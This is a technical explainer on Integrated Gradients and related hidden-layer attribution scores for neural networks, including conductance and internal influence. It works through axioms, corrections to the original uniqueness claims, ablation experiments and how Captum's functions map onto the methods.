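# Integrated Gradients on hidden layers and on outputs generated over time

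## Integrated Gradients and the models it is applied to

Integrated Gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It compares the output on the actual input with the output on a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each part's share is a number called its attribution, which is positive if moving that part from its baseline value to its actual value raised the output and negative if it lowered the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image classifiers, a translation system and a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. The mathematics also allows the parts to be numbers that the network computes in its hidden layers, and the output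 to be one step of a longer process, such as writing a paragraph.

### Why one gradient is not enough

Here, a neural network is a function $F$ that turns $n$ input features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into one number, such as the score for "cat". Its gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$, and the product $w_i x_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to the output. Multiplying gradients by feature values is therefore a natural first attempt at attribution for networks too.

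It fails because a gradient describes the function only near one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score assigns zero to $x$, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when an image classifier assigns 99.9% probability to a label, small changes to the decisive pixels hardly change that probability.

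### The formula

Integrated Gradients gets round saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

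A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, usually between 20 and 300 of them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line between them, the partial derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$. Their averages over the line are 1/3 and 2/3, and since each feature changes by 1, these are the attributions. They add up to 1, the difference between $F(1,1)$ and $F(0,0)$. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the averages. With a single step, this reduces to the gradient at the input times the feature values, which gives attributions of 1 and 2, for a total of 3 instead of 1. Four steps give about 0.47 and 0.94, and a hundred steps give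 0.338 and 0.677. The completeness residual is the difference between the computed total and the true change, about 0.015 at a hundred steps.

The two-to-one split in this example follows a general rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for a product of powers, measured from the baseline, each variable's share of the credit is proportional to its exponent. In $x_1^{100}x_2$, the first variable gets 100/101 of the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would split the credit equally, because it switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the equal split is naive. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on a different function, the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$,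 and thought the choice between the two results was somewhat subjective.

Attributions depend on the baseline as well as the function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of $F = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, because $x_1$ has the same value at the baseline and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline.

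### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an empirical way to judge attribution methods. A common test perturbs the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's score drops, but the perturbed image may be unlike anything in the training data, which could alone explain the drop. They could not think of a test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model, so they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. $A_i(x, x', F)$ denotes the attribution to feature $i$.

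- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the change in the output, $\sum_i A_i(x,x',F) = F(x) - F(x')$.
- *Sensitivity*, part (a): if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i \neq 0$.
- *Sensitivity*, part (b), also known as *dummy*: if $F$ does not depend on $x_i$ at all, then $A_i = 0$.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions, $A_i(x,x',aF+bG) = aA_i(x,x',F) + bA_i(x,x',G)$.
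- *Implementation invariance*: if $F(x) = G(x)$ for every $x$, then $A_i(x,x',F) = A_i(x,x',G)$, however different the two networks are inside.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then $A_i = A_j$.

Plain gradients break part (a) of sensitivity, as the flat function above shows. To test implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give the same output for every input. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the network by their own rules, give different attributions for the two networks at the input $(3,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both,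 because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

This axiom is weaker for hidden activations than for inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can have entirely different hidden layers, so the guarantee covers only the part of the network above the chosen layer.

### Path methods

The straight line is one of many routes from baseline to input. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any smooth curve with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The corresponding path method gives feature $i$

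$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

On the straight line $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the constant $x_i - x_i'$, which gives Integrated Gradients back.

Every path method is complete, and the proof takes three steps. Follow the output along the curve by setting $g(t) = F(\gamma(t))$. By the chain rule, $g'(t) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)$, which is the sum of the quantities inside the integrals above. Hence

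$$\sum_i A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

By the fundamental theorem for line integrals, the total attribution depends only on the path's two endpoints, but each input's share depends on the path between them. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with $F = x_1x_2$ and a rising curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the curve, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it within the unit square. The two areas always add up to 1, but a curve that sags below the diagonal gives more to $x_2$, and one that bulges above it gives more to $x_1$. Completeness is therefore no reason to prefer one path over another. A small completeness residual is evidence that the numerical integration was accurate, not that the path was sensible.

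The 2017 version of the theorem assumed only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is not enough, because Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and still rises from 0 to 1 with a derivative of zero at almost every point. They prove completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary networks usually meet these conditions. An exception is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ along the diagonal, where the function has a kink at every point of the path, so the partial derivatives do not exist.

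### Cost sharing

The formula is older than its use on neural networks. It goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book on games with a continuum of players, and its early applications were to bills. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, considered an institution that buys a service in bulk and has to recover the cost fairly from many small users. The institution was Cornell University, according to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*. If $C(a)$ is the cost of producing quantities $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the Aumann-Shapley price of good $i$ is

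$$P_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(ta)\,dt .$$

Samet and colleagues suggest imagining production growing from zero to $a$ with the proportions between goods fixed. For each tiny batch along the way, the charge for each good is its current marginal cost, and the good's price is the average of these charges. Multiplying the price by the quantity $a_i$ gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

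For smooth cost functions without a fixed cost, these prices are the only ones that satisfy five axioms. Revenue must equal cost, which is the same requirement as completeness. Prices must add up when costs do, and they must adjust properly when the units change. Goods with the same effect on cost must have the same price. The fifth axiom, positivity, requires that no price be negative if producing more never lowers the cost. The 2017 list of axioms for neural networks has no counterpart to positivity, and this omission turned out to matter.

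### The uniqueness claim and its correction

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and part (b) of sensitivity, and that among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. For the first claim they relied on Friedman (2004), who proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive ways of sharing costs are sums of path methods.

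Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem applies to cost functions that start at zero, have continuous derivatives and never fall when demand rises, and it requires that no user's share be negative. Under these conditions, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is a weighted average of monotone path methods, in which each coordinate moves in only one direction. A neural network need not meet any of these conditions. Its output can fall when an input rises, and attributions must be able to go negative.

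Their counterexample uses $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, and follows the path from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first segment because $x_1$ is zero. The second segment gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1, and the third gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1. These sum to 0, which matches the change in $F$ between the endpoints. This method satisfies all four of the axioms in question. But a monotone path between the same points must keep $x_2$ at zero throughout, so it gives attributions of $(0,0)$, and no average of such paths can produce a −1. The 2017 claim is therefore false if it is read as Friedman's theorem would have it.

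Lundstrom and colleagues restore the missing positivity condition with an axiom they call *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that if $F$ never decreases along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$, then no attribution is negative. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom singles out the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The proof uses the fact that a network with continuous derivatives has bounded slopes between baseline and input, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. After a change of coordinates that moves the baseline to zero, Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the linear function's contribution. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max operations as long as the paths touch the kinks only in a negligible set of points. When they wrote, it was an open question whether the original four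 axioms, without positivity, still force the attribution to be an average of path methods whose paths may double back.

Paths that double back matter more for hidden layers than for inputs, where hardly anyone would choose such a path. As the input moves in a straight line, a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that conductance, an established score for hidden units, is a path method along the curve these activations trace. A unit can therefore receive a non-zero attribution even though its activation is the same at both ends of the path.

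The claim that symmetry makes the straight line the only possible path is also false. The axiom applies only when two features are equal at the baseline and equal at the input, so Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in that case and bend in all others. These paths also preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found an extra condition that, together with symmetry, leaves the straight line as the only monotone path method. It requires that attributions stay the same when somebody converts a feature to other units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusts the model to match. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) still makes the uncorrected claim, giving symmetry as the reason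 the straight line is the only possible choice between two hidden activations, although the axiom rarely applies there because two units will rarely have equal values at both ends.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates the list at each position in the text. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing list rather than replacing it. This running sum, carried from the bottom of the stack to the top, is called the residual stream.

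After any layer, the state of the model is therefore a table of activations with one row per token position and one column per hidden dimension. Because attention mixes information across positions, a row in a later layer no longer describes only the token at that position. We can split the network at any layer and write $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the activations from the input and $G$ computes the output from the activations. The formula for Integrated Gradients applies unchanged to $G$, because $G$ is also a function of a list of numbers.

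The model's final layer computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Integrated Gradients explains a single number, called the target score, which may be one logit, the logarithm of one probability, or a sum of such logarithms over several positions.

### Two ways of generating text

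Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, and that token is added to the input for the next step. The tokens produced so far form the generated prefix. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

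A masked diffusion language model starts with a special mask token in every position it has to fill. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes training the model to predict masked tokens at every position. At each denoising step, the model computes probabilities for the masked positions and fills in some of them, in an order set by the decoding procedure, until no masks remain. Attention runs in both directions, so a word near the end can influence one near the beginning. In Aswal and Hudelot's experiments, the 24-layer model DiffuGPT-M generates text in 64 such steps. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as its example. Because the model fills in the sequence in stages, one may ask which stage contributed most to the answer being Paris rather than another capital. Other diffusion models replace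 tokens with random ones instead of masks, or work on continuous vectors.

In either kind of model, the computation within one step is differentiable, so Integrated Gradients applies to it directly. Between steps, the model selects tokens, and that selection has no gradient.

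## Three ways to score a hidden unit

Choosing a hidden layer splits a network into two functions, $H$ below and $G$ above, so that $F(x) = G(H(x))$. Layer Integrated Gradients, conductance and internal influence all average the gradient of $G$ with respect to a hidden unit. They take that gradient at different activations and multiply it by different factors, so their scores can differ even in a tiny network.

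We can see this in a small network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$. The output is their product, $G(h_1, h_2) = h_1h_2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, both hidden units and the output also rise from 0 to 1.

### Layer Integrated Gradients

The function $G$ takes a candidate activation for the layer, runs only the layers above it and returns the target score. The candidate can be any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not some input would produce it. Layer Integrated Gradients first runs the network on the baseline and on the input to get the activations $h' = H(x')$ and $h = H(x)$. It then moves from one to the other in a straight line:

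$$\mathrm{LIG}_j = (h_j - h_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

This is the ordinary formula applied to $G$, so completeness holds: the scores add up to $G(h) - G(h')$, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$.

In the example, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Because $G$ is a product, its derivative with respect to each unit is the value of the other unit, here $\alpha$, which averages 1/2 along the line. Each unit changes by 1, so each gets 1/2. The lower part of the network affects these scores only through the two endpoints it supplies. Most points on the line are activations that no input produces. For example, the midpoint is $(1/2, 1/2)$, but $x = 1/2$ gives $(1/2, 1/4)$.

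For completeness to hold, all the units have to move together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related formula to find the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. The baseline activation comes from a second sentence, for example one with "The parent" instead of "The parents", and the target score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". As written, the formula moves one neuron at a time while the network otherwise processes the original sentence. In the product network, each unit would then get 1, because the other unit stays at 1 throughout, and the total would be 2.

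### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from the attributions of the input features and ask how much of each passes through a given hidden unit. The chain rule splits the derivative of the output into one term per hidden unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Putting a single term of this sum into the formula for Integrated Gradients gives the part of feature $i$'s attribution that flows through unit $j$:

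$$\mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives taken at the input $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. One can picture these numbers as a table with a row for each input feature and a column for each hidden unit. Each row adds up to the feature's Integrated Gradients attribution. Each column adds up to the unit's total conductance, $\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_{ij}$, and the whole table adds up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

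The product network computes $F(x) = x^3$, whose derivative is $3x^2$. The term through $h_1$ is $h_2 \cdot 1 = x^2$, and the term through $h_2$ is $h_1 \cdot 2x = 2x^2$. Averaging these terms over $x$ from 0 to 1 splits the input's attribution of 1 into 1/3 through $h_1$ and 2/3 through $h_2$.

The table's separate entries link a hidden unit to particular parts of the input, which layer Integrated Gradients does not do. Dhamdhere and colleagues used these entries to study filters in a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. A filter is a group of hidden units that apply the same pattern detector at different places in the text. They searched for filters whose conductance for "this is not good" came mainly from the words "not good", and found three. They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network and selected those where any of the three had high conductance. Many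 of these sentences contained negations or weakened praise, such as "if not memorable", but some were errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad" and reacted more consistently to negation.

Lundstrom and colleagues add up the entries for one patch of an image. Computing each entry separately would be slow, so at every point on the line they nudge only the pixels in the patch and record how the hidden units change. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they chose a patch around the right-hand one. They then ranked the neurons of a convolutional layer by their conductance for that patch and set the top 1% to zero. The network's confidence in its label rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the input attributions moved from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. Setting the top 1% by total conductance to zero instead lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions over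 the image. This single example illustrates how a neuron's importance for one region can differ from its importance for the whole prediction.

### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

Computing conductance directly from its definition requires the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operations to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the computation scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that these derivatives are unnecessary for computing only the total for each unit.

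Let $\gamma(\alpha) = H(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the hidden activations while the input moves in a straight line. This is the induced path. Start from the sum over input features and move it inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(\gamma(\alpha))\,\sum_i \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')\,d\alpha .$$

Along the line, input feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$. By the chain rule, the inner sum is therefore the rate at which unit $j$'s activation changes, $\gamma_j'(\alpha)$. This leaves

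$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(\gamma(\alpha))\,\gamma_j'(\alpha)\,d\alpha ,$$

which is the formula for a path method, with the hidden layer as the input and the induced path as the route. In the example, the induced path is the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$. The derivative with respect to $h_1$ is $\alpha^2$ and $h_1$ moves at rate 1, while the derivative with respect to $h_2$ is $\alpha$ and $h_2$ moves at rate $2\alpha$. The integrals are again 1/3 and 2/3. Conductance and layer Integrated Gradients therefore use the same endpoints and the same function $G$, and differ only in the path between the endpoints.

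The result also gives a simple algorithm. Run the network on $n$ evenly spaced inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ between the baseline $x^{(0)} = x'$ and the actual input $x^{(n)} = x$. At each step, multiply the gradient with respect to the unit by the change in its activation since the previous step, and add up the products:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(H(x^{(k)})\big)\,\Big(H_j(x^{(k)}) - H_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big).$$

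One backward pass per step is enough for the whole layer, so this takes about as much compute as ordinary Integrated Gradients. In the example, four steps give 0.47 and 0.78, while a hundred give 0.338 and 0.672, which are close to the exact values.

The conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019) describes this approach as treating the hidden activations as inputs to the rest of the network. This is accurate but also describes layer Integrated Gradients, and the two are easy to confuse. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes conductance as an integral along a straight line from a reference activation to the actual one, which is layer Integrated Gradients. In the product network, using layer Integrated Gradients instead of conductance would change the score of $h_2$ from 2/3 to 1/2.

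The conference version also contains a theorem that covers both methods. It states that if activations take discrete values within fixed bounds, the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy at the hidden layer are weighted combinations of path methods, including those whose paths double back. The theorem doesn't determine which path to use, but Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer the induced one because it keeps the hidden scores consistent with the input attributions.

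### Internal influence

Internal influence averages the gradient over the same inputs as conductance but does not multiply it by the change in the unit:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(H(x' + \alpha(x - x'))\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, this is the average of $\alpha^2$ for $h_1$ and of $\alpha$ for $h_2$, or 1/3 and 1/2. The scores add up to 5/6, although the output changed by 1. They are slopes, measured in output per unit of activation, so they need not add up to the change in the output.

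A slope also depends on the unit's scale. Suppose we double $h_2$ to $2x^2$ and halve its outgoing weight, so that the output is $h_1h_2/2$. The network still computes $x^3$, and layer Integrated Gradients and conductance still give $h_2$ scores of 1/2 and 2/3. But the internal influence of $h_2$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

The formula above is a special case of a measure that Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, designed for a different purpose. They wanted to find the units that matter to a network's behaviour across many inputs, such as all images of pelicans. Their measure is the average gradient over any distribution of inputs $P$:

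$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(H(x)\big)\,P(x)\,dx .$$

If $P$ is a single image, this is the gradient at that image. If $P$ is spread evenly over the line from a baseline to an input, this is the path version above. Leino and colleagues mostly used the images of one class. They also let the user choose the quantity to explain. To find what distinguishes a sports car from a convertible, they explained the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". The most influential unit responded to the part of the image containing the car's hard top.

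Their main experiment used a layer of 4,096 units in VGG16, an image classifier. For a given class, they kept the units with the most positive and the most negative influence and set all the others to zero. They tried different numbers of each and kept the combination that recognised the most images of the class. The reduced networks often did better than the full one. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw images, compared with 71% for the network reduced by influence and 21% for one reduced by average activation. For pelicans, the figures were 65%, 95% and 79%. None of these networks wrongly applied the label to other images. Selecting by influence matched the full network with as few as 1% of the units, while selecting by activation needed at least half. Searching over combinations tends to raise scores, but both selection methods used the search. The results are good evidence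 that average slopes over a class can locate units the network uses for that class.

Leino and colleagues derived the measure from their own axioms. One, *linear agreement*, requires that a feature's influence in a linear model equal its coefficient. This rules out completeness, because a complete method gives the coefficient times the feature's change. Another, *distributional marginality*, requires that the score depend only on the network's behaviour on inputs that $P$ can produce. They argue that a network's behaviour on other inputs is unpredictable, and they note that Integrated Gradients may violate this axiom. A line from a black image to a photograph passes through many images unlike the training data.

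### What each score measures

Layer Integrated Gradients takes the change in output between two hidden states and divides it among the units, assuming the layer moves in a straight line from one state to the other. Its scores therefore depend only on those two states and the part of the network above the layer. Conductance divides the same change but follows the path the lower part of the network produces as the input moves, so in the example it gives more to $h_2$, which rises fastest where the gradient is largest. Internal influence measures how strongly the output would respond, on average, to a small change in the unit's activation.

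Finding which units account for a particular prediction requires one of the first two scores, while internal influence is the natural choice for finding units to adjust. Leino and colleagues make a similar distinction between attribution and influence, and suspect that the two have complementary applications. They object to requiring completeness of an influence measure, and point out that some power indices in game theory, which measure a player's importance, also lack it.

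Completeness is useful in practice because it lets the scores of several units be added. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied Integrated Gradients to the hidden units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with ten steps and the highest logit as the target score. For each of 50,000 images, they added up the scores at all image positions within each channel, the set of outputs of one filter, to get the channel's net effect on the prediction. Few channels had large net effects on any one image. An active channel could lower the logit, which its activation alone would not show because activations in this network are never negative. The scores add up to the target score's change from the baseline. The paper describes them as adding up to the target score itself, which is true only if the target score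 at the baseline is zero.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) applies the same kind of addition to language models. It uses conductance to score each token position at each layer, with the next token's logit as the target score and all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

### The counterexamples

Dhamdhere and colleagues give examples of small networks for which simpler scores are wrong. Each network has one hidden unit in the relevant layer, so that unit should get credit for the whole change in the output.

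In the sign example, a hidden unit computes $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The slope of the output with respect to $y$ is always 1, so internal influence is +1, while conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this disagreement in sign highly undesirable. It is undesirable in a measure of attribution, but +1 is correct as a slope, because raising $y$ would raise the output, and the output fell here because $y$ fell.

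The paper's other examples concern the gradient at the actual input times the activation. Saturation can make this product too small, just as it does for input features. If $y = 2x$ and the output is $\min(y, 1)$, the product at $x = 1$ is zero, while conductance is 1. (The paper has "max" instead of "min", which would not saturate.) The product can also be too large. If $y = x$ and the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$, then at $x = 1 + \varepsilon$, for small positive $\varepsilon$, the output and the conductance are both $\varepsilon$. But the gradient is 1 and the activation is $1 + \varepsilon$, so the product is $1 + \varepsilon$. (The paper uses an input of $1 - \varepsilon$, where the example fails because the gradient is zero.)

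Because the layer has only one unit, completeness alone determines that unit's score. Layer Integrated Gradients would therefore pass all these tests too, so the examples favour conductance only over scores that do not satisfy completeness.

### Ablation tests

In an ablation test, an experimenter disables a hidden unit and measures how far the output falls. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran one on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, disabled them one at a time, and compared their conductances with the drops in the predicted label's pre-softmax score. They repeated the procedure with three other ways of scoring filters. The average correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence, 0.07 for activation and 0.92 for gradient times activation.

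Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test artificially favours gradient times activation, because disabling one filter at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient. In the product network, setting either hidden unit to zero while the other stays at 1 removes the whole output, so both ablations cause a drop of 1. The gradient at the input times the activation is also 1 for both units. Conductance gives 1/3 and 2/3, and it cannot match both drops because its scores must add up to 1 while the drops add up to 2. A high correlation with single ablations is therefore evidence only that a score predicts the effects of single ablations, and a complete score has to differ from those effects whenever units interact.

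This objection is not a defense of internal influence, whose scores did worse in a second test. On 100 sentences run through the sentiment network, the correlations were 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient times activation, 0.19 for activation and −0.43 for internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the factors that internal influence leaves out, since the embedding values in this network are mostly negative.

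They also counted how many filters they had to disable before Inception's prediction changed. When they started with the highest-conductance filters, it took 3.7 on average, and ten or fewer were enough for 97 of the 100 images. Disabling the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. The conference version of the paper leaves out these ablation studies.

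Shrikumar and colleagues disabled many neurons at once in a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations had changed most from the baseline, reset them to their baseline values, and measured the difference between their total score and the actual change in the output. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 458 for conductance and 457 for the gradient times the change in activation. In the second, it was 256 and 255. Adding up gradients along the path therefore didn't help here, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising, because the simpler score fails under saturation. DeepLIFT with its default rules had errors of 422 and 146 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance at ten steps. They still saw a reason to use conductance, because DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance.

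Lundstrom and colleagues averaged conductance over the training images of ResNet-152, another image classifier, and removed neurons in order of their averages. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring ones first generally preserved accuracy better than removing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They think importance is spread evenly among that layer's neurons, as one might expect in a classifier with 1,000 categories.

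### The feature-selection test

If a filter is important for a class of images, it should help to recognise that class. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this with four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. They scored every filter on 30 images per label, selected a few filters with the highest totals, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. They then tested the classifier on 20 new images per label. The conference version adds a similar test on text, in which the classifier predicts whether the answer to a question is a number, a date, a yes or no, a string or a list. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

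| Score used to select filters | Images, 5 filters | Images, 10 filters | Images, 15 filters | Images, 20 filters | Questions, 5 filters | Questions, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 92.1 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 91.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

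Conductance did best in every column. Its lead over gradient times activation on images shrank from 12 points with five filters to about 3 points with twenty, so its advantage matters most when few filters are selected. The image figures are averages over the four sets, and for water vessels internal influence was slightly ahead at fifteen filters. A filter can score well on this test by carrying information about a class, even if the original network doesn't rely on it. The test therefore complements the ablation tests, which measure what the network relies on. Neither experiment included layer Integrated Gradients, so they don't show whether the induced path gives better scores than the straight one.

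### What the Captum functions compute

Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Its function names do not always match the names used in the papers. The table lists the relevant functions and their exact values for the product network. The descriptions are based on Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*.

| Function | What it computes | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
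|---|---|---|---|
| `LayerIntegratedGradients` | Layer Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `LayerConductance` | Total conductance of each unit | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| `NeuronConductance` | Conductance of one chosen unit, split by input feature | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| `InternalInfluence` | Average gradient along the line of inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `LayerGradientXActivation` | Gradient at the actual input times activation | 1 | 1 |
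| `NeuronIntegratedGradients` | Input attributions for the activation of one chosen unit | 1 | 1 |

The last function is the most likely to mislead. Shrikumar and colleagues used the name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" for their fast way of computing conductance, which Captum implements as `LayerConductance`. Captum's `NeuronIntegratedGradients` instead treats the hidden unit as the output and attributes the change in its activation to the input features. It ignores everything above the unit, so it cannot show whether the unit mattered to the prediction.

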